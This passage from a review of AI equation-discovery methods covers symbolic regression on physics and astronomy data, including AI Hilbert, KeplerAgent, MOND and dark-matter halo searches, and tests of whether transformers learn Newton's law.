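Setting the forces equal gives w² = Gm₁/(d²d₂). The first rule gives d₂ = m₁d/(m₁ + m₂), so

p = 2π √(d³/(G(m₁ + m₂)))

The search sees only the masses, distances and periods. For binary stars it returned three formulas, here in units that make the true one √(d³/(m₁ + m₂)):

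| Formula for the period | Largest error on the data | Largest departure from the theory at the same points | Variables with the correct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long sum beginning 1/(d²m₁²) + 1/(dm₂²) | 0.15% | 0.50% | None |
| (√d³ + m₁³m₂/√d)/√(m₁ + m₂) | 0.31% | 0.31% | None |
| √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)) | 0.53% | 0.08% | All three |

All three formulas fit the data to within about half a percent, and ranking them by fit would put the nearly correct one last. None follows exactly from the axioms, so the program calculates how far each formula's periods are from those the axioms imply. The last column shows whether this difference grows when the program widens the range of one variable tenfold.

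The same check can show that a formula is only a good local approximation. For the planets of the solar system, the best formula was √(0.1319d³), which ignores both masses. It stays within about 0.5% of the theory because the Sun is so much heavier than any planet. The check showed, without observations of heavier bodies, that the formula would fail for larger masses.

The derivation of Kepler's law above needs no data, because Cornelio and colleagues assume that the axioms are correct and complete, and in that case the law already follows from them. Data matter more when theories compete, because formulas that fit the data well can count against a theory. Another test used measurements of how much moving clocks slow down. When a Newtonian assumption replaced the constant speed of light in the axioms, the theory implied no slowing, and every formula that the search had found was far from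 that prediction.

### Theories with gaps and mistakes

AI Hilbert searches the data and the theory together. Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert*, write each axiom as a polynomial that equals zero. A new law follows if someone can build it by multiplying the axioms by other polynomials and adding the results. For circular motion, let v be the speed, r the radius, w the rate of rotation and p the period divided by 2π. The axioms are v − wr = 0 and wp − 1 = 0. Then

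p(v − wr) + r(wp − 1) = pv − r

so pv = r follows, and the multipliers p and r are the proof. The program looks for the law and its multipliers at the same time. It minimises the law's error on the data plus a penalty for any part of the law that the axioms cannot produce.

To measure how much data an axiom can replace, Cory-Wright and colleagues removed some or all of the axioms behind Kepler's law and gave the program noise-free data. With a complete theory, the program needs no data. Without the rule for the centre of mass, it needed 46 data points to recover the law, and without any axioms it needed 71. With fewer points it returned wrong formulas, but their total error on the data was always below 0.00001, so the fit could not be used to tell whether the program had enough data.

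They also added a false axiom, m₁p² = 0.1319d³, a formula that AI-Descartes had found for planets around other stars. It omits the smaller mass, so for two equally heavy stars it gives a period 41% too long. Given four observations of binary stars and a limit of five of the six axioms, the program left out the false one and derived Kepler's law. The result is encouraging, but the limit forced the program to leave out at least one axiom, and a scientist rarely knows how many accepted assumptions are wrong.

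A correct derivation need not identify a cause. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) use the philosophers' example of a flagpole and its shadow. Given the angle of the sun, one can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height or the pole's height from the shadow's length, but only the pole explains the shadow.

### Searches with and without assumptions

Cory-Wright and colleagues report that AI Feynman recovered all 100 of the Feynman equations from 100,000 noise-free observations each, while Eureqa, an older evolutionary program, recovered 71. The programs differ in other ways, so AI Feynman's structural assumptions may not account for all 29 extra equations. The test also suits AI Feynman because many textbook physics formulas have symmetries or are separable. With only ten slightly noisy observations per equation, AI Feynman recovered 40 of 81, and the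 search inside AI-Descartes recovered 49. Ten points are very few for training the neural network that AI Feynman's symmetry tests depend on.

KeplerAgent, the agent from *Think like a Scientist*, uses a language model to look for structure first and then set up the search accordingly. It can plot the data, look for symmetries, give PySR a template such as f(x₁, x₂) + g(x₃), or run SINDy with a symmetry imposed. The paper compares it with two other methods on ten systems of two equations each:

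| Method | Equations recovered without noise, out of 20 | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| KeplerAgent | 15 | 9 |
| PySR | 8 | 3 |
| LLM-SR | 6 | 2 |

In one run, the data came from two quantities, u and v, that react and spread through space. An ordinary SINDy search missed the measured rates by 70% on average. The agent then called its symmetry tool, which trains a small network to predict the rates and looks for symmetries in its predictions. The tool returned a matrix with zeros on the diagonal and −0.678 and 0.680 off it. The language model identified this as an approximate rotation of u and v, and passed an exact rotation to SINDy.

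Assuming that rotating u and v rotates their rates of change in the same way removes most of the candidate equations. Two cubic polynomials in u and v have 20 coefficients between them, but this assumption leaves only four free. SINDy now returned all the right terms, with coefficients close to the true ones, and the error fell to 15.6%. But the agent was told to continue until the error was below 0.1%, which the noise made impossible. Although it already had the right form, it kept changing the settings until it reached its limit of ten steps.

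This run is the paper's best evidence that a symmetry helps, since SINDy failed without the symmetry and succeeded with it. However, the table compares whole systems, and the paper reports no run with only the symmetry tool switched off. PySR also ran with fixed settings on one equation at a time. Seven of the ten systems come from a well-known textbook, so the language model may have recognised some of them. Rounding the matrix to an exact rotation is also risky, because a system that is only nearly symmetric would get the wrong equation.

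### Newton's law of gravitation from orbits

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from the motion of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons (31 bodies) over 30 years. They trained a neural network to predict each body's acceleration, then used PySR to find a formula for the forces inside the network. Of the more than 100 million formulas PySR tried, the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity had Newton's form.

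They built two of Newton's other laws into the network. Following the second law, it adds up the forces on a body and divides by an adjustable number, the mass, to get the acceleration. Following the third law, it computes one force for each of the 465 pairs of bodies and applies it to the two bodies in opposite directions. For spherical symmetry, they rotated the whole solar system at random during training so that the network could not treat the plane of the planets as special.

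Newton's third law makes it possible to find the masses. Without it, doubling a body's mass and every force on it would not change the network's predictions. The law requires the forces that body exerts on the others to double too, which would make their predicted motion wrong. This works only for bodies that noticeably pull on others. The estimated masses were off by 9.1% on average, and by 1.6% after Lemos and colleagues put the discovered formula into the network and fitted the masses again. The largest errors were for bodies with little influence on their neighbours.

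Lemos and colleagues say the rediscovery was possible only because of these assumptions, in particular Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry. Their main experiments use all of the assumptions together, so the results do not show how much each one contributed. The network also included the idea of a force between two bodies from the start, so the search had less to discover than Newton did.

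### A search said to assume no physics

In a 2009 *Science* paper, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson described a program that searched data from moving springs and pendulums for quantities that stay constant. They reported that it found Hamiltonians (energies written in terms of position and motion), Lagrangians (kinetic minus potential energy) and other laws "without any prior knowledge about physics".

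Looking for a constant quantity is harder than it sounds, since the number 7 is constant too. Schmidt and Lipson therefore scored a candidate f by whether it predicted how the measured variables change relative to one another. For two variables x and y, their published method for larger systems calculates

A = ∂f/∂y + (∂f/∂x)(dx/dy)

B = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y)(dy/dx)

and compares A/B with the measured dx/dy. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, show that this comparison is empty. Multiplying B by dx/dy gives A, so A/B equals dx/dy whatever f is. Every formula gets a perfect score, and a search has nothing to go on. They confirmed this with Schmidt and Lipson's own recording of a spring. The published score was flat, while a score built from Hamilton's equations of motion was highest at the spring's energy.

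Since the program did find real laws, Hillar and Sommer infer that it must have used a different score. Their reconstruction replaces A and B with ordinary partial derivatives. For a position x and its velocity v, a formula then scores well if

v ∂f/∂x + (dv/dt) ∂f/∂v = 0

The energy satisfies this condition because of Hamilton's equations. If the plus sign is changed to a minus, some Lagrangians satisfy it, and the condition becomes Newton's second law. They conclude that the score already had these laws built into it.

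How much physics this condition assumes depends on the system. For a single pendulum, the left side is the rate at which f changes, so the condition requires only that f is conserved. The search was looking for a conserved quantity, so it would be harsh to count this requirement as knowledge of mechanics. With several moving parts, the condition requires each part's contribution to be zero separately, which is a much stronger assumption. The energy of a double pendulum doesn't satisfy it exactly, because when the upper arm is momentarily at rest, the first term is zero and the second usually is not. The reconstruction therefore doesn't fully explain how the program found that energy, one of its most impressive results.

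The algebra establishes that the published score cannot have guided the search. It is less certain which score did, and how much physics it contained. *Science* rejected the comment, and the original description has persisted. In 2022, Lemos and colleagues still wrote that Eureqa, the program that grew out of this work, finds such formulas without strong priors about physics.

### When the assumption is false

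A false assumption about structure can lead the search to a wrong equation that still fits the data well. Suppose the pendulum has slight friction, so its acceleration is −sin x − 0.01ω, but the user restricts the search to equations that conserve energy. For swings of up to 0.5 radians, the friction term is at most 0.005, half the standard deviation of the noise in the earlier example, so the search can return −sin x with a good score. The real pendulum loses half its swing in about 22 oscillations, while the returned equation predicts no loss. More data would reveal the misfit, but the search could not correct it because the energy requirement excludes the true equation.

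Background theory can fail in the same way. Cornelio and colleagues also studied Langmuir's law for the amount of gas that sticks to a surface, which is derived by assuming that all the sites on the surface are alike. For methane on mica, the formula derived from this theory differs from the measurements by up to 12.6%, and a rival formula differs by at most 4.9%. But the rival gives a negative amount of gas at low pressure, so the theory is the better guide. For isobutane on silicalite, the derived formula is off by up to 51%. Another formula is off by at most 10% and has the form expected for a surface with two types of site, so a user who insisted on the theory that all sites are alike would have chosen the worse formula.

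Language models have unstated assumptions about which equations are likely, because their training text includes the textbook laws. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* tests whether an agent will give up a familiar law when the data contradict it. It pairs simulated worlds that obey a textbook law with "twisted twins" that obey a slightly different one. The agent, a version of Claude Code with Python tools, gets a table of observations with neutral variable names. An equation counts as predicting well if it passes tests on both the continuation of the recorded motion and motion from a new starting state.

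| World | Textbook law | Law in the twin | Twin runs that predicted well | Twin runs that recovered the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drag | Proportional to speed | Speed to the power 1.6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Gravity | 1/r² | 1/r^2.3 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Spring | Proportional to x | x to the power 1.3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Pendulum | sin x | sin x × (1 + 0.4\|x\|) | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Across all the worlds, the agent gave 20 answers that the checker could read. Four were verified recoveries, six were predictive alternatives, three were unstable recoveries and seven were failed discoveries. Two of the four verified recoveries came from worlds with the textbook law, so the agent found an equation that was right in both respects for only two twins.

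In one drag run, the agent estimated the exponent at about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but chose linear drag because it was simpler. The linear equation passed both tests, with errors of 0.023 and 0.084 against a limit of 0.10. In a pendulum run, the agent returned a straight line with errors below 0.01.

The gravity data made the familiar inverse-square law much harder to keep. Under that law, an orbit closes on itself. With an exponent of 2.3, the point of closest approach in a nearly circular orbit shifts by about 70 degrees each time around. In one run, the agent used this shift to reject Newton's exponent and arrived at 2.30. Most of the gravity equations still failed the prediction tests, probably because small errors in their constants built up over several orbits. Under drag, errors shrink instead, because everything slows down and even a wrong law soon predicts nearly the right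 motion.

These numbers do not show how often familiarity was to blame. Only 23 of the 60 planned runs had started when the paper appeared, and just two of the graded runs used a textbook law. The study also did not compare the agents with a program such as PySR, which is not trained on textbooks. If PySR also returned linear drag from the same tables, weak data would be a likelier explanation than familiarity. One of the two remaining worlds was faulty because it had a conserved quantity that the designer had not intended, and agents repeatedly found it.

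## Searches on real measurements

Real measurements bring difficulties that data generated from a known equation do not. Researchers have to estimate the size of the noise, and a single mistake, such as a wrong distance scale, can shift every reading in the same direction. They often cannot choose the range of the measurements either. An astronomer, for example, cannot move a planet to fill a gap in the data. Because the true equation is unknown, researchers usually compare the result with the accepted law, which may be an approximation or still disputed.

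### Two formulas that failed outside their range

In 1766 Johann Daniel Titius noticed a pattern in the distances of the planets from the Sun, and Johann Elert Bode made it widely known from 1772. If the Earth's distance is 1, the rule is

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth and so on. Mercury is an exception and gets 0.4 alone, since n = −1 would put it at 0.55.

| Body | n | Distance by the rule | Actual distance | Error of the rule |
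|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | none | 0.4 | 0.39 | 3% |
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 | −3% |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 | 5% |
| Ceres (found 1801) | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 | 1% |
| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0% |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.54 | 5% |
| Uranus (found 1781) | 6 | 19.6 | 19.19 | 2% |
| Neptune (found 1846) | 7 | 38.8 | 30.07 | 29% |

The rule was proposed before Uranus and Ceres were discovered, so it predicted both distances. Uranus was decent evidence for the rule. Each planet known at the time was between 1.4 and 3.4 times as far from the Sun as the one before it, and a planet placed at random in that range (on a logarithmic scale) would match the rule as closely as Uranus did about one time in twenty. Ceres was weaker evidence than it seemed, because asteroids fill a broad belt between Mars and Jupiter and one of them was likely to be near the predicted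 2.8 AU. By 1807 astronomers had found three more bodies in the belt, and the rule is 19% too high for one of them, Vesta. It is also 29% too high for Neptune, which was discovered later, and no accepted theory yields the rule.

A modern search also found an exponential plus a constant, the same form as the rule. Aldeia and colleagues included a data set of eight such distances in their comparison, and the closest formula was 0.34e^(1.51n) − 0.87 in rescaled units, with an R² of 1.00.

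Wilhelm Wien's radiation law of 1896 failed in a different way. It gives the intensity of the light that a hot, perfectly black body emits at wavelength λ and temperature T:

intensity = (a/λ⁵) e^(−b/(λT))

For a body at 1,500 kelvin, this is too low by only 0.007% at a wavelength of 1 micrometre. The error is 15% at 5 micrometres and 59% at 18, the longest wavelength that Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim reached in 1900. Later that year Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum measured at 51 micrometres, where Wien's law is 83% too low. They found that the intensity at long wavelengths rises in proportion to the temperature, whereas Wien's formula levels off. Max Planck looked for a formula that did both, and arrived at

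intensity = (a/λ⁵) / (e^(b/(λT)) − 1)

Wien's law failed even though Planck had earlier derived it from thermodynamic arguments. Planck found the new formula first and then derived it by assuming that energy comes in discrete amounts. Desmond calls this the most notable case of a scientific law found by fitting.

An equation search in 1896 would have had little chance of finding Planck's law. At a wavelength of 1 micrometre, it would have needed about 130,000 readings accurate to 1% to favour Planck's law over Wien's by 3 units of log-likelihood, and Wien's formula is also shorter. At 51 micrometres, one reading is enough. Wien's law remains a good approximation at short wavelengths, as a cubic approximation does for small swings of a pendulum. The Titius–Bode rule, by contrast, has no theory behind it that could be used to work out where to trust it.

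### Visible matter and acceleration in galaxies

Stars and gas in the outer parts of galaxies move faster than the gravity of the visible matter can explain. Most astronomers attribute the difference to dark matter. In 1983, Mordehai Milgrom proposed instead that the laws of motion or gravity change at very low accelerations, an idea known as modified Newtonian dynamics (MOND).

Let x be the acceleration that the visible matter should cause and y the acceleration that astronomers infer from the motion, both in units of 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. In MOND, y = x when x is large and y = √(g₀x) when x is small, where g₀ is a constant of about 1.2. MOND does not specify the formula between these limits. Dark matter could produce many different relations, depending on how galaxies form, so the form of the relation matters to the dispute. Astronomers had mostly fitted formulas designed to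 have MOND's limits.

Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2022), in *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, tested every formula of up to nine nodes instead, about 22 million in all. They used 2,696 measurements from 147 galaxies and ranked the formulas by description length. The winner was

y = 0.84(|x − 0.02|^0.38 + x)

It beat the best of the usual MOND formulas by 56 nats, which corresponds to odds of more than 10²⁴ to 1.

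Despite those odds, the winning formula would be a strange law. Its first term is zero at x = 0.02, so the predicted acceleration there drops to about a tenth of its value on either side. The six best formulas all have a kink near this point, which lies within the measured range. Desmond and colleagues could not trace the kink to any feature of the data. They think it is the shortest way for a formula to change its slope quickly. They saw no principled reason to exclude such formulas, although a physicist who assumed that the law is smooth would have rejected all six.

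Most of the best formulas also lack MOND's limits. At large x, the best one gives 0.84x instead of x, and at small x, most of them approach a constant.

### Testing the search on mock galaxies

These results seem to count against MOND, but that depends on what the search would have returned if MOND were true. To find out, Desmond and colleagues kept the real values of x and the real uncertainties, and replaced only the measured accelerations. They calculated new ones from a standard MOND formula,

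y = x / (1 − e^(−√(x/g₀)))

added random noise of the stated size, and ran the same search. They combined ten such data sets to reduce the influence of luck, then scaled the scores back to the size of one.

Fifteen formulas scored better than the one that generated the data. The top-scoring formula, √x + 0.63x + 0.009, beat the generating formula by 6.3 nats, or more than 500 to 1, but at large x it gives 0.63x where the generating formula gives x. Most of the top ten had the wrong limits. We should therefore not expect the search to return MOND even if MOND is true, and its failure to do so on real galaxies does not refute the theory.

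This kind of check is useful for any search where someone can state a rival theory and describe the noise. If the search recovers the theory from mock data but not from the real data, that is evidence against it. If the search fails on both, the data are not sufficient to test the theory, perhaps because there is so much noise that a simpler formula is more probable than the true one. An ordinary benchmark cannot show this because its data do not have the same range and errors as the measurements of these galaxies.

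MOND also predicts that the gravity of neighbouring galaxies alters the motions inside a galaxy. Desmond and colleagues generated more mock data with this external field effect included. The table shows how many nats each formula was behind the best one in the search:

| Formula | Real galaxies | MOND mock data | MOND mock data with external field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential MOND formula (the one above) | 58 | 6 | 53 |
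| "Simple" MOND formula, y = x/2 + √(x²/4 + g₀x) | 56 | 24 | 50 |
| "Simple" formula with external field | 157 | 145 | 130 |
| Two power laws joined smoothly | 35 | 17 | 24 |

MOND generated the data in the last column, yet the two usual MOND formulas are 50 and 53 nats behind the winner. On the real galaxies they are 56 and 58 nats behind, so a gap of that size could arise because those formulas leave out the external field. The formula that generated the data in the last column is even further behind, at 130 nats. Its fit is within 2 nats of the winner's, but stating its 59 nodes takes 140 nats.

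On real galaxies, unlike on the mock data, the formula with the external field fits 40 nats worse than the winner, even before any penalty for its length. Either this version of MOND is wrong or the mock noise is too simple. There is some reason to suspect the noise, because all the formulas fit the mock data much better than the real data. An error in a galaxy's estimated mass shifts all its points together, but in the mock data each point's error is independent.

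The first set of mock data also points to a fault in the scoring. The winning formula's log-likelihood was about 41 higher than the true formula's, or 4.1 after the scores were divided by ten. Luck can hardly explain a gap that large, since the best of 22 million useless terms would typically gain only about 17. Kronberger and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers, later reported that the likelihood used in the galaxy study can significantly bias the fitted constants because of how it treats errors in x. Their replacement recovered the constants of mock galaxies without that bias. More galaxies of the same kind would not have helped with the old score, because a bias in the likelihood grows with the amount of data.

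In an exhaustive list of formulas ranked by the new score, the best formula with up to 10 nodes had a different form from the best with up to 12. An evolutionary search found neither in 50 runs. It also missed the best formulas for a second set of real measurements, of friction in rough pipes, where the true relation is still unknown after more than eighty years. These misses could be detected only by comparing the search's results with the exhaustive list.

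### The expansion of the universe

Desmond describes a similar search for the rate at which the universe expands. Astronomers measure how much the expansion has stretched the light from a distant object. If the wavelength has grown by a factor of 1 + z, z is the redshift, and a higher redshift means an earlier time. In the standard theory, the expansion rate H follows the Friedmann equation,

H² = H₀²(Ω_Λ + Ω_m(1 + z)³)

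where H₀ is the present rate and the two other constants give the shares of dark energy and matter.

The search used two sets of data separately, 32 measurements based on the ages of galaxies and 1,590 exploding stars:

| Data | Best formula for H² | Advantage over the Friedmann equation | Formulas that beat the Friedmann equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages of galaxies | θ(1 + z)² | 7.12 nats (1,240 to 1) | 38 |
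| Exploding stars | θ(1 + z)^(1+z) | 4.91 nats (136 to 1) | 36 |

Desmond does not conclude that the Friedmann equation is wrong. Both winners have five nodes, compared with seven for the Friedmann equation, and the data cover too small a range of redshifts to outweigh that difference. For the exploding stars, the reason is easy to see from a series expansion. With θ set to 1, the winning formula is

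1 + z + z² + z³/2 + …

With a matter share of one third and H₀ also set to 1, the Friedmann equation is

1 + z + z² + z³/3

so the two differ only from the third power on. Desmond says the same of the formula for the galaxy ages, but that one expands to 1 + 2z + z². The Friedmann equation always has equal coefficients for z and z², so it cannot match. The curves are still fairly close. With H₀ = 70 and a matter share of 0.3, the Friedmann equation gives expansion rates of 70, 123 and 208 at redshifts 0, 1 and 2, and the rival can give 63, 126 and 189.

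Taken as a law, the first winning equation describes a universe that has always expanded at a constant speed, with neither the early slowing due to matter nor the later acceleration due to dark energy. The second already gives an absurd expansion rate at a redshift of 9, about 5,500 times that of the Friedmann equation. The search did not use astronomers' independent evidence about such early times or general relativity, from which the Friedmann equation follows.

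The choice of prior matters even more when there are very few data. Desmond also searched for a formula for the energy of the field that may have driven inflation, a proposed burst of expansion just after the Big Bang. There are effectively only three numbers to fit. The formula with the shortest description was exp(−exp(exp(exp φ))), where φ is the strength of the field, and Desmond doubts that it could come from a sensible theory of particles. With a prior that favours formulas resembling published theories, either θ₀(θ₁ + (log φ)²) or θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ) ranked first, depending on which list of operations the search used.

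### Dark matter haloes

If dark matter exists, it forms large clouds, called haloes, around galaxies and clusters of galaxies. Astronomers usually describe how the density falls with distance r from the centre by the Navarro–Frenk–White (NFW) profile, which came from computer simulations:

density = ρ₀ / ((r/s)(1 + r/s)²)

Here s is a distance that differs between haloes. The density falls roughly as 1/r near the centre and as 1/r³ far out. Astronomers can test this profile through weak lensing, the slight distortion of background galaxies by a cluster's gravity.

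In *Constraining dark matter halo profiles with symbolic regression*, Martín, Yasin and colleagues (2025) started with mock data. They generated 150 artificial clusters with the NFW profile and searched 36,217 formulas. The NFW profile ranked first when the errors were 1% or 5% of the signal. At 20%, 40% and 60%, it ranked below θ/(r²(r + 1)), which has one fitted constant per cluster where NFW has two. Both formulas fall as 1/r³ at large distances, where the lensing measurements are most precise, and they differ mainly near the centre. The NFW profile stayed in the top ten at every noise level.

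In the search on real data, it came 221st. Martín, Yasin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolically regressing dark matter halo profiles using weak lensing*, used 149 clusters and 134,239 formulas of up to ten nodes. The winner was

density = 1 / (a(br)^(r²))

with a and b fitted separately for each cluster. It beat the NFW profile by 64 nats with the same number of constants. Its advantage came entirely from a better fit and a shorter form, since its constants took more nats to state.

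This evidence against the accepted formula is weaker than it first appears. It seems much stronger than in the case of MOND because, judging by the mock data, the NFW profile should have stayed near the top. But the mock clusters were easier because they were less noisy. Under the definition of signal-to-noise ratio used for the real clusters, even the noisiest mock clusters would have a ratio of about 3, while the median real cluster has 1.25.

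The ranking also depends on how one writes the NFW profile. When the data cannot distinguish a constant from zero, the program sets it to zero to shorten the description length. This makes the density proportional to 1/r³ if the constant is s, but removes the halo if the constant is 1/s. The two versions can produce the same curves, but the second ranks 2,436th because its description length is 187 nats longer, almost three times the gap between the first version and the winner. Another common formula, θ/r², ranked 903rd even though the program had set its constant to zero for 130 of the 149 clusters, leaving them with no matter.

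The winner may not be right either. With nine readings per cluster and two fitted constants, a correct formula with correctly estimated noise should leave a misfit (half the sum of squared errors, each divided by its variance) of about 520. The winner leaves 601 and the NFW profile 685. In the mock data with 5% errors, the NFW profile left 618, compared with an expected 600. The real errors are therefore probably larger than assumed, or both formulas are wrong. The analysis included only the error from the varied shapes of the background galaxies, and omitted the smaller effects of other matter along the line of sight and differences between haloes.

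Several of the leading formulas are also hard to accept as physics. The top-ranked formula has r² in the exponent, so it would need another constant if astronomers changed the unit of distance. The sixth-ranked formula, proportional to r²e^(−λr), falls to zero at the centre of the cluster, leaving a hole there. The data start well outside the centre, so they provide little evidence for or against such a hole. The choice of formula also affects estimates of how much matter the universe contains, because cosmologists base these on cluster masses. The masses that Martín and colleagues calculated from their best formulas were higher on average than those from the NFW profile.

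### Known laws in the 2025 SRBench comparison

Aldeia and colleagues ran 25 programs 30 times each on 12 data sets connected with known laws or empirical regularities. Seven of the sets contain measurements, and the other five are simulations with 1% to 20% noise. The programs recovered very little:

| Measured data | Rows | Formula closest to the accepted one, in rescaled units | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
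| Leavitt's law for pulsating stars | 26 | −0.94 log P | 0.97 |
| Hubble's law for receding galaxies | 32 | 0.090 + D | 0.86 |
| Tully–Fisher relation for spiral galaxies | 18 | −0.93 ΔV | 0.93 |
| Kepler's third law | 6 | 1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78 | 1.00 |

Aldeia and colleagues count only Leavitt's law as retrieved, by a program called ITEA. This count is strict, because it excludes 0.090 + D, the equation found for Hubble's law. Hubble's law states that a galaxy's speed is proportional to its distance D, so that equation has the right form apart from a small offset, which the earlier SRBench rule would ignore. The equation found for Kepler's law is clearly wrong, despite its perfect R².

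For almost every data set, no program found a formula that was both shorter and more accurate than the accepted one. For the Hubble and Tully–Fisher data, some formulas had a higher R² than the accepted laws, but they were longer. Aldeia and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the longer formulas were fitting noise. The galaxies in Hubble's data also move independently of the general expansion, so even the correct law cannot reach an R² of 1.

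Testing on held-out data does little to prevent a wrong choice here, because useless terms often pass a test on randomly held-out data, and the held-out quarter of Hubble's data is only eight galaxies. Each data set had 750 runs, and the comparison shows the best results on the test data, so some longer formulas were almost certain to beat the true law.

Edwin Hubble's 1929 data also contain an error that no equation search could have found. He estimated that a galaxy's speed increases by about 500 kilometres per second for each megaparsec of distance (about 3.3 million light years), roughly seven times the modern value of about 70. His distances were far too short, but by roughly the same factor for all the galaxies, so the points still lay near a straight line, which is the correct form of the law.

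### How often a good fit misleads

Four of the measured data sets have a well-known law, and the programs recovered one of the four laws. Even if these were a random sample of scientific problems, that result would be compatible with a true recovery rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%. The sample is not random, because people had already found all four laws by hand, which suggests that such laws are easier to find than most. Titius–Bode and Wien are famous partly because they failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often formulas fail in general. The galaxy, expansion and halo studies come from overlapping groups of researchers who used the same selection criterion on noisy data.

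An equation search would be most useful on problems where the correct equation is unknown, but on those problems nobody can count how often it selects the wrong one. A false formula also goes unnoticed until someone measures outside the range of the data it was fitted to. Such measurements came 80 years after the Titius–Bode rule and four years after Wien's law.

Mock data can show how often a search selects a false formula, but only for a particular theory, range and kind of noise. A researcher could, for example, generate a thousand data sets from MOND and count how many lead the search to a false formula. Desmond and colleagues combined their ten sets into one, which shows which formulas tend to score best but not how often each one does. The odds that a search calculates from description length cannot replace this count. In the mock data with the external field, those odds were more than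 10⁵⁶ to 1 against the formula that had generated the data.

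## AI systems that look for laws and mechanisms

An equation search returns a formula that people can read and check. Other AI systems predict without stating any formula, or run their own experiments and explain the results in words. It is harder to tell whether a good prediction from these systems comes from the right law, so researchers have devised new tests.

### A network trained to predict orbits

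In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that predicts the motion of planets has learned Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated 10 million solar systems, wrote each as a sequence of positions, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict each position from the earlier ones.

The network reached an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems outside its training data. That figure alone means little, because a planet as far out as Jupiter moves so slowly that repeating last week's position already gives an R² of about 0.9999. But the network clearly beat that rule and could continue an orbit accurately for a long time.

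Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network used Newton's law by training it further to predict forces. They showed it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. They also trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 other solar systems, then gave PySR its predictions together with the true masses and distances. If the network had learned Newton's law, PySR should have returned m₁m₂/r². Instead, PySR returned five different formulas across five samples of solar systems. None contained both masses and the distance, and one, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), contained only one mass. PySR found the correct law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

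Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The five formulas are weak evidence for this, because PySR returns complicated formulas even for a constant plus noise. If the network's predictions had no regular connection with mass and distance, PySR would probably still return a different odd formula each time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the network had no law of force than that it had several.

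Predicting the size of the force also requires the planet's mass, which its orbit barely reveals. The force is proportional to that mass, but a planet twice as heavy follows practically the same path. The mass mainly affects how much the star wobbles. Jupiter moves the Sun by about 0.005 astronomical units (one unit is the Earth-Sun distance), but the network received positions rounded to steps of 0.014. A network could therefore model gravity perfectly and still get the force wrong. Having it predict acceleration instead would have avoided this problem. The objection is weaker for our own solar system, where the network could have learned each planet's mass from the forces it was given, and it did badly there too.

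Vafa and colleagues ran a more general test that did not require the network to predict forces. They made 100 small data sets in which the answer was a simple function of the system's state, meaning its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They trained the network briefly on each set and checked how it filled in the missing answers. A network that works from the state should give similar answers for similar states. This one often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

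Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest a reason. They took networks that had learned to predict the next move from a record of the game and trained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but its legal moves frequently matched the real board's. The original training score depended only on the next move, so a network could do well without distinguishing boards that allow the same moves.

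### Limiting what the network can see

*From Kepler to Newton*, a reply by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), argues that the transformer lacked three simple assumptions about the physical world.

Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random code, so their network had to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network's codes still gave only a rough map of space, with an R² of 0.86 between the true coordinate and the best linear estimate. A network cannot accurately compute distances, or the inverse-square forces that depend on them, without accurate positions. Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates.

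That change made small errors grow when the network predicted many steps ahead from its own earlier predictions, until the planet fell into its star or flew off to infinity. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct errors.

The network now predicted well, but it still encoded the forces only roughly. The third assumption was that the future depends only on the immediate past. For a short time step, Newton's laws give

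next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet circles its star at radius 1 with an acceleration of 1, each time step lasts 0.2, and the planet's last two positions were (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). In a straight line, the planet would move next to (1.020, 0.199). The star's pull subtracts 1 × 0.2², or 0.04, from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places. A network can therefore predict the next position from the last two if it can compute the acceleration.

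Liu and colleagues therefore compared networks that saw up to 100 past positions with networks that saw only two. They measured how accurately a weighted sum of each network's internal activity could reproduce the force, and did the same for the shape of the elliptical orbit:

| Past positions the network sees | Force (R²) | Ellipse (R²) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 | Higher |
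| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 | Lower |

With a long memory, the network works like Kepler, fitting an ellipse to the whole orbit and continuing the curve, while with a short memory it computes forces, like Newton. The Keplerian network predicts better because noise affects it less, so anyone who chose between the two by prediction error would reject the one that computes forces. If every recorded coordinate has an error of size σ, continuing a line through the last two positions multiplies that error by √5, or about 2.2. An ellipse fitted to 50 positions averages the errors out and typically lies within about 0.2σ of the true orbit.

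The good result for force in the first row is less surprising than it looks, because by the formula above, the acceleration is proportional to the predicted position minus a simple combination of the two input positions. A network that predicts accurately and still has both inputs available internally will therefore encode the force almost automatically.

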